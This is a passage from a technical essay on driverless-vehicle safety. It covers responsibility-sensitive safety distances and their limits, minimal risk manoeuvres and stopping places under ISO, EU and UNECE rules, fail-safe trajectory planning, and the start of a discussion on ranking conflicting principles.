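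In real traffic, a vehicle has several other vehicles nearby, so it calculates the highest acceleration that RSS allows with respect to each of them and stays within the lowest limit. This works only because a vehicle never has two incompatible duties under the RSS definitions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

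Cars also have a separate safe distance sideways. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they must respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. If a car in the next lane drifts towards a driverless vehicle, the drifting car's basic duty is to stop moving sideways, and the driverless vehicle's is not to move towards it. If the other car keeps drifting, rule 5 applies, and the driverless vehicle must brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

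Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no collisions would occur if all road users complied, a result they call "utopia". Others have checked one part of the argument, the following-distance rule, by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the rule in KeYmaera X, a program for verifying proofs about software that controls moving objects, and extends the result to code that runs in a simulator.

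The proof is sound, but its conclusion holds only if its assumptions do. The vehicle must know the positions and speeds of the cars around it, its own brakes must deliver b_min, and no car may brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume that the hardware works and the software has no bugs. They leave breakdowns to a separate field called functional safety, so RSS, as first published, covers avoiding harm but offers very little on stopping after a fault.

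### Pedestrians and people out of sight

RSS applies the same ideas to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing in a residential street might start walking at any moment in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that this person has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², and so could move 50 centimetres. A vehicle must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the formula gives only about 5 with the same values.

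The duty also depends on who has priority. In a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. At a crossing where the vehicle has a green light, it may pass at normal speed on the assumption that a person waiting on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out while the vehicle still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for it to stop and it hits her, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS.

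Hidden people are harder to deal with. In the example from the first section, the vehicle cannot see the woman behind the parked van until the last moment. RSS lets the vehicle assume a maximum speed for a hidden person. If she is two metres from the vehicle's path, she needs 1.3 seconds to reach it at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. A child running at 4 metres per second would need only half a second. A vehicle that prepares for the walker can therefore pass the van much faster than one that prepares for the child. Someone has to choose which pedestrian speed to assume, because it cannot be derived from the mathematics of RSS.

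### Who chooses the numbers

Any choice of values trades safety against progress. A higher b_max accounts for more of the drivers who brake unusually hard, but it also lengthens the required gap. If b_max were infinite, the last term of the formula would vanish and the safe distance in the example would be 81.5 metres, as though the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore think regulators should set the values, since these determine what all road users may assume about each other.

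The closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions is standard 2846, published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Developers have to consider these assumptions whether they use RSS or another safety model. One question in the overview is whether a vehicle should expect road users to jump sideways into the road without warning. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) covers how to find values for the assumptions, update them as a scene develops and validate the choice. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the standard, dated 2025.

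Engineers can estimate these values from traffic data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does this for four scenarios, deriving limits that each have a measurable rate of occurrence. It leaves junctions, roundabouts and hidden road users to future work. The method defines "reasonable" behaviour by how often it occurs, but someone must still decide how rare a behaviour has to be before vehicles may ignore it. Suppose drivers exceed the chosen b_max in one hard stop out of 10,000. If a hard stop occurred on each of Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California, the assumption would fail about 36 times a week. Most of those failures would be harmless, because the formula also assumes that the rear car was accelerating and used its whole response time. This extra margin is a good reason to accept worst-case values that may look excessive individually.

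Other researchers think the margin is too large. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which suits a safety guarantee but makes them less useful for finding the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces worst-case assumptions with a division of responsibility learned from real driving data. The vehicle relies on other drivers to do roughly as much to avoid a collision as drivers usually do in that kind of scene. This makes it less timid, but the learned division reflects how people actually drive, including when they drive badly.

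### Ice, hills and unequal brakes

The most thorough examination of the RSS following-distance formula came from Koopman and colleagues, who wanted RSS to succeed and worked on a joint project with Intel, which funded the research. They found the formula valid in common situations but identified an error that appears when the rear car has the better brakes.

Suppose a car doing 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, and both brake at the same time, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 3 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the car needs 56 metres to stop and the lorry 67, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first two seconds and gains 10 metres on it. If the gap were less than 10 metres, the car would hit the lorry before either had stopped. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is less than b_max. The exclusion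 is harmless as long as every vehicle uses the same cautious b_max, but not if a vehicle adjusts b_max to the lorry ahead to follow it more closely. Koopman and colleagues therefore added a second calculation for the gap during braking, and in such cases the vehicle uses the larger result.

Their other objections concern the road. A car's braking depends on the grip between tyre and surface, which falls on wet or icy roads. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. Overheated brakes or worn tyres reduce b_min further. The two cars may also have different grip on the same stretch of road, for instance when the front car brakes on a cleared track in the snow while the rear car's wheels are slightly to the side, on ice.

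Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), where the front car can brake at up to 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more, it needs a gap of about 41 metres. On ice, where it may brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A vehicle that always kept a 695-metre gap would be safe in this respect but nearly useless, because other drivers would be unlikely to tolerate it in dry summer weather.

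Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice". Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst conditions within each part, and the vehicle switches between parts as conditions change. It might switch to the icy one before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. If outside events force it out of the whole ODD, it enters a defensive mode, which in most cases means stopping. The proof then holds within each part, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has chosen the right one. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the risk, but engineers can identify where it lies and test for it.

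*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance continuously. It keeps the structure of the RSS formula but replaces b_min with the braking that the reported road surface allows, up to the mechanical limit of the brakes. With the other values as in the earlier example, a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, gives a gap of about 27 metres, and a coefficient of 0.3 gives about 78 metres. If the software mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the vehicle will follow too closely while calculating that the gap is safe.

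### What the sensors miss

The most serious practical objection to RSS is that perception can fail, and every quantity in the formula that describes another car comes from the vehicle's sensors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that, under rule 1, nothing guarantees that the vehicle will avoid hitting the car ahead if its perception system does not detect that car. Bad weather makes the problem worse because it lengthens braking distances, so the vehicle has to detect obstacles earlier, while its sensors may perform poorly.

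Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed using at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object, so that the vehicle would miss an object only if both failed together. This redundancy helps, but the subsystems may not be fully independent, since heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time. Koopman and colleagues add that measurements always contain some random error, so a run of bad readings could cause a crash even if each sensor is accurate on average. Averaging more readings would reduce this error, but the vehicle has to brake within a fraction of a second and cannot wait for them.

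Another answer is to leave more room when visibility is poor. *VLM-CASE* adds a margin that grows with speed and disappears when the view ahead is perfect. An exponent between 0 and 1 determines how quickly the margin grows as visibility worsens. At 0.5, losing a quarter of the visibility already adds half of the full margin, so the vehicle drops back early. Hasuo describes related attempts to make RSS conditions tolerate errors in measured positions, or to use the confidence scores that neural networks attach to their detections.

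Extra room helps when the vehicle is unsure where a detected object is, but not when it has missed a pedestrian altogether. *Hermes Seal* (2026) presents a cryptographic method for a vehicle to prove to others that it is keeping its RSS distance from a detected object, without revealing its speed or location. In the paper's example, a vehicle at 30 miles per hour needs 25.6 metres to stop for a stop sign. The method has the same limitation as extra room, because even a trustworthy proof does not cover a sign that the vehicle never detected.

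### From "no harm" to "no blame"

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to give the proper response. Hasuo concludes that a vehicle that follows the five rules is not responsible for any accident, and sees this as one of the model's main attractions. Manufacturers currently face liability with no clear limits, which may discourage them from selling driverless vehicles. A recording showing that a vehicle complied with a mathematical rule would be strong evidence that it behaved responsibly.

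Avoiding responsibility for harm is a weaker aim than avoiding harm. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light and is hit is injured just as badly whether or not the vehicle was to blame. None of the official texts in the previous section limits the duty to avoid harm to accidents that are the vehicle's fault. A careful driver with a green light would slow down for someone at the kerb who is looking at a phone. RSS allows a vehicle to do this but does not require it.

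The definition of responsibility may also leave an accident with no clear culprit, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept. Suppose a driverless vehicle follows a car on a motorway, and that car swerves at the last moment to reveal a third one standing still. To be prepared for this at 30 m/s, the vehicle would have to stay around 45 metres behind the car in front, even with very strong brakes, and they note that motorway drivers commonly keep less distance. Under RSS, the vehicle may therefore assume that the driver in front is behaving properly. If it then hits the stationary car, it is not responsible. The driver who swerved acted improperly but was not in the collision.

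Mathematics also cannot determine what counts as responsible driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving. What counts as assertive or aggressive depends on what a particular society accepts, so a gap that seems rude in one city may be normal in another.

The best defence of RSS is that it sets a minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed its limits for extreme cases and hope that vehicles will rarely need them. A planner can still slow down for the person with the phone, and Rule 5 requires a vehicle to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. This defence holds if a regulator treats RSS as one requirement among several, but not if a manufacturer offers compliance as proof that its vehicle avoids harming people, which RSS does not guarantee.

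### More situations, and a place to stop

Even as a minimum, RSS covers only the situations for which someone has written and proved a rule. Hasuo thinks that producing a complete set of rules would be a huge task, and that engineers would struggle to prove that a modern driving system, full of machine learning, obeys even the existing ones. To avoid much of this difficulty with proof, he recommends a safety architecture in which a complex controller normally drives the vehicle while a simple program monitors the RSS conditions. When the vehicle is about to violate a condition, the program hands control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. Engineers then have to verify only the monitoring program and the basic controller. In situations that no rule covers, the complex controller keeps driving without a guarantee of safety.

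Traffic law fills some of the gaps. In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) point out that codes such as Britain's Highway Code often concern particular road features, such as roundabouts and crossings, and argue that a complete set of checks needs both kinds of rule. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the RSS approach to junctions. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS distance to space out aircraft in urban air corridors.

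Goal-aware RSS is the extension most relevant to stopping safely after a fault. The original RSS rules can keep a vehicle from hitting anyone without ever getting it to the side of the road. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how the extension guarantees that the vehicle reaches a goal as well as avoiding collisions. In the test case, a vehicle has to pull over in traffic and stop at a set place on the hard shoulder.

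The method splits the manoeuvre into stages and works backwards from the last one. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, two lanes away from the shoulder. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least that far before the stopping place. If each lane change takes four seconds, the two changes cover 160 metres, so the vehicle must begin the first at least 210 metres before the stopping place. Each stage also requires safe gaps to the surrounding cars. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how the requirements of all the stages combine into one condition, which the vehicle can check before it starts the manoeuvre. If the condition is true, the proof guarantees that the vehicle will reach the stopping place without a collision.

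Such a guarantee would be very useful to a vehicle with a failed camera, provided it could still measure the gaps around it. A brake fault is harder to handle because it changes the numbers in the proof. If the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s² instead of 4, the safe following distance in the earlier example grows from 56.5 to 117 metres. A vehicle that was keeping a correct gap of 60 metres is now much too close, although nobody has done anything wrong. It also needs 100 metres of hard shoulder to stop instead of 50, so its planned stopping place may now be too near for it to stop there safely.

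## Stopping safely after a fault

A fault can change which stops are possible, as the weak brakes did in the last example, so a vehicle has to work out what it can still do before it heads for a stopping place. The fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which the international standard ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The driving that leads to this condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

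A minimal risk condition is only the least risky condition available at the time and may still be dangerous, as Kröger and Brettin stress in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (2026). Under the usual definition, a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway with its hazard lights on is in a minimal risk condition if it had no better option.

The manoeuvre also differs from an emergency stop. Under the ISO standard, it aims for the safest achievable stop, which is often not the quickest, and it may break a traffic rule if that reduces the risk. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout, so a vehicle heading for the hard shoulder still brakes for a pedestrian.

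### The steps of a fallback

Suppose a robotaxi's front camera fails while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. The vehicle has to detect the fault, determine what still works, choose a stopping place, drive there, stop, warn others and call for help.

A camera failure is easy to detect if the camera stops working, but harder if its images become slightly blurred. Comparing the camera with the radar might show that their data conflict, but not which sensor is wrong. The ISO standard covers neither the detection of failures nor the decision to start the manoeuvre, because too many different events can trigger one and the industry has no agreed way to classify them. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons, including software errors, lost radio connections, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the driving.

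The next step is to judge how much the fault matters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the system to diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. A minimal risk manoeuvre is compulsory only if a failure prevents this. If a fault does not significantly reduce performance, the system has to respond safely but does not have to perform the manoeuvre. The principle "when a fault occurs, move safely to an approved stopping area" is therefore stricter than EU law if read literally. A car that lost one of two identical cameras would have to pull over, and an unnecessary stop on a fast road has its own risks.

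The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry guidance document, relates the response to the abilities that remain.

| Fault | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One of several redundant parts fails | The whole driving task, perhaps at lower speed or on fewer roads | Finish the trip |
| Main power fails, backup power takes over | Steering, brakes, propulsion and sensing, for a limited time | Leave the lane and park |
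| An axle breaks | The ADS, but not full control of the vehicle's motion | The ADS makes a controlled stop in the vehicle's path |
| Backup power fails as well | Only a separate vehicle function | That function stops the vehicle in its path |

The function in the last row is called a failure mitigation strategy. The vehicle performs it, not the ADS, so the resulting stop does not count as a minimal risk condition, though it would look the same to a driver behind.

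Where the vehicle stops and how it gets there depend on the fault. The EU regulation sets a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s², about half of what good tyres allow on a dry road, but permits harder braking after a severe failure. If the fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for how well they still work. The regulation also requires a vehicle to aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident. Moving off again can seriously harm someone under the car, as happened in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco.

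Once the vehicle has stopped, it has to stay in place. The consortium recommends holding it with a mechanism that works without power, since a dead battery may be the reason for the stop. Under the EU regulation, the system must signal a major failure to passengers, other road users and any remote operator as soon as it detects the failure. Where a remote operator is part of the safety concept, passengers must have an audiovisual link to that person. Passengers also need a way out of the stationary vehicle in an emergency.

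### Types of stop

ISO 23793-1 divides stopping manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane (types 1 and 2) and stops on the road shoulder (type 3). Type 1, the simplest, is a straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without following the lane. In type 2, an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. The published standard sets requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2, and ISO registered a separate project for type 3 in August 2024.

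A type 1 stop can take a vehicle out of its lane on a bend. Braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 96 metres. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a vehicle that travels straight ahead for that distance ends up about 4.7 metres to the side of its original path, more than the width of a lane. It could be on the hard shoulder or in front of a lorry, depending on which way the road curves. A type 2 stop is therefore better for a car that can still detect the lane markings and steer. The standard also allows a vehicle to change type during the manoeuvre, which it might need to do if its steering failed while it was heading for the shoulder.

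The 2019 guidance uses two broader classes. In "park vehicle", the ADS can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects well enough to leave the driving lane and park. In "stop-in-path", it can only make a controlled stop in its current path. The consortium prefers parking but accepts a stop in the path as a minimal risk condition, for instance when floodwater or a fallen tree blocks the road, or when redundant sensors give contradictory readings.

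Traffic can also turn one class into the other. A vehicle on reserve power in stop-and-go traffic may run out before it reaches the side of the road. At some point, it should abandon parking and make a controlled stop while it still has enough power. The consortium asked standards bodies to develop criteria for when to make this switch but offered none. It recommended that vehicles always keep the ability to make a controlled stop, even while trying to reach a better place to stop.

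### Whether a stop in a live lane can count

In an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the American legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE's Level 4 becomes meaningless if "minimal risk condition" means whatever stop a system can manage. A system that can only brake in its own lane would then qualify as Level 4, because it always reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. Yet such a system has long been the standard example of Level 3.

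Smith proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best stop the vehicle can achieve given everything that has gone wrong. The "expected" one is the best stop a working ADS could achieve in the same vehicle on the same road. A system that reaches the attainable condition but not the expected one has failed, even if it could not have stopped any better at the time.

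He illustrates this with three vehicles that stop in a live lane. One has a broken driveshaft, and another is on a narrow road that a blizzard has made impassable. No ADS could have moved either to the shoulder, so both meet the expectation. The third has hit a deer and lost the sensors it needs to check for a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but its ADS has still failed because the wheels and brakes work and the shoulder is free.

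On this view, a stop in a live lane can meet the standard only if the road or the rest of the vehicle rules out anything better. A manufacturer can't lower the standard by leaving out backup power or a second set of sensors. Smith doesn't think every failure to meet it deserves blame, since no amount of redundancy prevents all of them.

Smith's proposal depends on separating the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, which he admits is difficult. If the part that applies the brakes breaks, that might count as an ADS failure in a purpose-built robotaxi with tightly integrated systems, but not in a converted family car that had the same part before its conversion. The distinction doesn't change what the car should do after hitting the deer, but it helps regulators classify systems and investigators judge them afterwards.

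Smith's other proposal was a hierarchy of stopping conditions, running from a stop in a live lane to a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a car park and the front of a hospital emergency department. BSI, the British standards body, has since published a ranking, which García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues describe in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (2026). From lowest to highest risk, it runs as follows:

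1. Designated parking area
2. Lay-by
3. Hard shoulder
4. Soft shoulder
5. Side road
6. Bus or cycle lane
7. Stop in a lane that completely blocks traffic

The weather, traffic, shape of the road, passengers and cargo all affect how risky each stopping place is. An empty bus lane at three in the morning may well be safer than a hard shoulder on a blind bend. A vehicle can also lose its abilities gradually, so it needs several levels of minimal risk condition to choose from. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argued for hierarchies for this reason in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. Kröger and Brettin cite Gyllenhammar and colleagues' view that whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it.

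### The fallback clauses

Like the German act, the EU regulation requires a faulty vehicle, or one at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), to stop in the safest possible place. The EU regulation also requires the choice of place to account for the surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. Neither text ranks the possible places.

A late amendment to the UN's global technical regulation, recorded in UNECE's *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the annexes. It also confirmed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in that annex. The new term is weaker, because an engineer can show that a stop reduced the risk without showing that no other stop would have reduced it further.

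The end state is not yet settled. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle in this condition is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. Example locations include the vehicle's own lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the motorway exit and the nearest parking space, which cover nearly all of BSI's ranking. The drafters had considered explaining how different classes of system should handle the fallback, but UNECE's *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) recommended leaving this out until the next phase because the experts had not fully explored the differences.

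According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed in April 2026 to make the guidance firmer by requiring a vehicle that leaves its ODD to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The requirement would apply to both classes of system, and a vehicle that tried to stop this way but failed could still comply. The ISO standard, however, allows a vehicle to break traffic rules during the manoeuvre when that reduces the risk.

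The reporting duties have a related gap. Manufacturers must report cases in which the ADS needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) points out that they need not report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define which stopping places are unsafe. They also need not report conflicts that occur while the vehicle is in the condition. A robotaxi that stopped across the exit of a fire station would therefore not count as a failure under this heading. Authorities could learn from these reports how often vehicles fail to stop, but not how often they stop somewhere dangerous.

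### Who approves a stopping area

None of these clauses makes anyone responsible for approving individual stopping places, so the word "approved" in the running principle has no settled meaning. The manufacturer decides which places the software will consider, an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety concept, and a road authority decides where to build lay-bys. A company could mark acceptable places on its map in advance, with the road authority's agreement. Each place would still need a live check, because a broken-down van may later block a lay-by that an official has inspected.

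García and colleagues consider three stopping places that road authorities could provide for automated vehicles. The hard shoulder is the riskiest but usually the nearest. An emergency refuge lane is safer. It is a row of parking slots just beyond the hard shoulder, which a vehicle reaches by driving along the shoulder at no more than 30 km/h. The safest is a "safe harbour", a small car park on the unused land between the exit and entry ramps of a junction, with a barrier between it and the motorway, but only vehicles that can still drive as far as the junction can use it.

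Three drivers tested how long each slot should be by pulling their own cars in ahead of a parked car, ten times at each of three speeds. At 30 km/h, the slots they needed averaged between 12.4 and 12.9 metres, so the researchers recommend at least 13 metres, nearly three times the length of the cars. A refuge with five slots would be about 81 metres long, including an 8-metre taper at each end, and would need extra room for a tow truck. But the tests used human drivers in undamaged cars, and the researchers acknowledge that a vehicle with extensive sensor failures may need more space.

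Five slots may be plenty for isolated faults but far too few in a storm, when every automated vehicle on a road can end up outside its ODD within minutes. García and colleagues expect the hard shoulder to remain the solution in severe weather. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that several robotaxis in Austin in 2024 responded to bad weather by pulling over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.

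Some roads have no refuge or usable shoulder, so the vehicle can only stop in its path. Kröger and Brettin suggest changing the ODD so that a vehicle may drive only where it could stop at an acceptable level of risk. This would exclude many bridges, tunnels and narrow roads that the same vehicles can handle when nothing is broken.

### Stopping now or driving on

Braking at 4 m/s², the robotaxi with the failed front camera can stop in its lane in about 7 seconds and 96 metres. A bus stop 100 metres ahead is practically out of reach, because the vehicle would have to start braking within about 0.13 seconds and steer into the bay while braking. To reach a refuge 2 kilometres ahead at 60 km/h, it would have to drive for two minutes with damaged sensors.

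A vehicle that has lost a sensor can drive at 60 km/h only if its remaining sensors can detect hazards far enough ahead for it to stop. With a response time of one second and the same braking at both speeds, it needs about 51 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 124 metres from 100 km/h. If the radar and side cameras can reliably detect a person only 30 metres ahead, 60 km/h is too fast, and the vehicle must drive more slowly and take longer to finish the journey.

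The choice depends on the total expected harm on each side. The following quantities are enough for a simple comparison:

- *L* is the expected harm per minute of standing in the lane.
- *S* is the expected harm per minute of standing in the refuge.
- *D* is the expected harm per minute of driving with the fault.
- *t* is the driving time to the refuge.
- *T* is the time the vehicle stands still before someone removes it.
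- *q* is the chance that it breaks down on the way and ends up standing in the lane anyway.

Stopping now costs *L·T*. Driving on costs *D·t* for the journey, plus *S·T* if the vehicle arrives or *L·T* if it does not. Driving on is therefore better when

D·t < (1 − q)·(L − S)·T

Suppose a damaged vehicle can either stop in its lane or drive for two minutes to a refuge that is ten times safer. Help takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle has a 20% chance of breaking down before it reaches the refuge. With these invented numbers, driving on is better as long as each minute of driving is less than 10.8 times as dangerous as a minute stopped in the lane. If an operator could clear the lane within five minutes, the limit would fall to 1.8. A company with a fast recovery service should therefore let its damaged vehicles stop in the lane more often than a company with a slow one, even if the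 vehicles are identical.

The answer also depends on the road. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes 1.6 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary robotaxi until the last 80 metres, even an attentive driver may hit it, so *L* is very high. *L* is much lower on a straight city street where traffic moves at 30 km/h.

Blocking a lane can also harm people who never come near the vehicle. Tandon and colleagues cite reports that a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance. They argue that the usual approach to fallback wrongly assumes that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. Such cases are rare, but a fair estimate of *L* must include them, because an estimate based only on collisions would make stopping immediately look safer than it is.

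If only the stopping place mattered, driving to the refuge would always be the better choice, however bad the sensors were. According to García and colleagues, BSI has proposed assessing the trigger, the manoeuvre and the final condition as a single "minimal risk event". The inequality follows this approach. None of the official clauses gives values for *D* or *L*. Engineers could estimate them in simulation for each combination of road type and fault, and store a maximum driving distance for each, so that the vehicle only has to look it up.

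### Keeping a safe stop ready

In fail-safe planning, a vehicle prepares a safe stop before it needs one. If it waited until after a fault, it might have to plan the stop with the parts that had failed. Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff, two researchers in Munich, did much to develop the method.

Several times a second, the planner proposes the next short stretch of driving and a fail-safe trajectory, a path from the end of that stretch to a safe state, usually a standstill. A checking program then works out every place that other road users could occupy at each moment. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) explains that the fail-safe trajectory passes only if it never overlaps with these places, even under worst-case assumptions. If it passes, the vehicle drives the proposed stretch; otherwise, the planner tries another proposal.

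*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains why this works. The vehicle starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory and drives a new stretch only after verifying another fail-safe trajectory that starts where the stretch ends. If it finds none in time, it follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous step. A safe stop is therefore always available, by the same kind of induction as in the proof for responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).

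The braking rate also affects ordinary driving, because the check has to cover the whole stop. A gentler stop takes longer, so other vehicles can reach more places before it ends. Suppose a neighbouring car is travelling at 100 km/h and might brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s². After the 7 seconds our vehicle needs to stop at 4 m/s², that car could be anywhere along a stretch of more than 190 metres. If our vehicle planned to brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in half the time, and the stretch would be about 60 metres. With very gentle fail-safe stops, the planner would reject many harmless manoeuvres, and the vehicle would drive too cautiously. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise, and the EU later adopted the same figure as its target.

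This method suits a camera failure well. The vehicle can follow the stored trajectory for a few seconds without new images because the check already allowed for the worst that other road users might do. This works only if the system had detected the road users around it before the fault. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. A stored trajectory meets this requirement because the system analysed the surroundings beforehand.

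Designers can also combine fail-safe planning with software whose decisions are hard to predict. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to choose driving actions while a separate program computes fail-safe solutions in parallel. Each solution leads to an "invariably safe state", which remains safe indefinitely.

A brake failure undermines fail-safe planning, as it does RSS. A failure of the main computer is less serious if a backup controller holds a copy of the latest trajectory. The guarantee also depends on how the safe state is defined. A vehicle stopped in a live lane stays safe only as long as everyone behind it keeps their distance and pays attention. Fail-safe planning provides the controlled stop that vehicles should always have available under the 2019 guidance, but it doesn't by itself get them to a refuge.

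### After the stop

The texts give much less detail about what happens after the vehicle has stopped. The EU regulation allows the vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition once its own self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard is stricter and always requires human involvement. If the cause remains, the EU regulation lets an operator ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but the operator may not drive it. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a vehicle that cannot leave by itself.

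Moving a faulty vehicle is most urgent, and most dangerous, when it has stopped in a motorway lane. At 6 km/h, it takes half a minute to cover 50 metres. Kröger and Brettin warn that the connection to the operator might drop halfway, that the vehicle might swerve into a worse lane, and that it might confuse drivers who expect it to stay still. On a hard shoulder, the operator has more time and may be right to leave even a repaired vehicle there if rejoining fast traffic would be riskier than waiting.

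The operator must judge all this mainly from data sent by the vehicle that has just failed. Kröger and Brettin worked through five causes of a stop with small groups of experts, following each chain of events to its possible outcomes. In most cases, the vehicle could reach a minimal risk condition. Many chains then ended with the partly defective vehicle returning to traffic for a while to reduce the risk, with the operator responsible for how it drove. The operator may sometimes have to choose between leaving the vehicle in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

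## Ordering the principles when they conflict

The two principles can conflict when a robotaxi's front camera fails. Stopping at once may be the best way to "avoid harming people", but to "move safely to an approved stopping area" the car would have to drive another two kilometres. A company that wants its vehicles to handle such cases consistently has to rank the principles in advance. The simplest ranking is strict priority, in which any gain on a higher principle outweighs any loss on lower ones.

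Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, set out in the 1942 story "Runaround", are the best-known example of ranked principles. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other two. Mathematicians call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. In the story, though, the second and third laws behave more like weights than a strict ranking. The robot circles a pool because a casually worded order draws it in as strongly as the danger drives it away.

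### Why the safest vehicle never moves

Suppose a robotaxi can take either of two routes. One takes ten minutes, with a 1.0 in 100 million chance of seriously injuring someone. The other takes an hour, with a 0.9 in 100 million chance. If "avoid harming people" has strict priority over the passenger's time, the vehicle must take the hour-long route. Over a billion such trips, this would prevent about one serious injury and add about 95,000 years to passengers' total travel time.

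If the software counts only its own vehicle's collisions, refusing the trip is safer still, because a parked car doesn't hit anyone. But the passenger may then drive herself, which puts everyone at greater risk. Asimov's clause about inaction would cover that risk, though the software would then have to predict what people do when it refuses to drive them.

Strict priority also makes the lower principles almost irrelevant. The robotaxi with the failed camera would consider the approved stopping area only if it estimated exactly equal harm from stopping and from driving on, which almost never happens when the estimates are calculated to several decimal places.

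### Thresholds, weights and groups

One remedy is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

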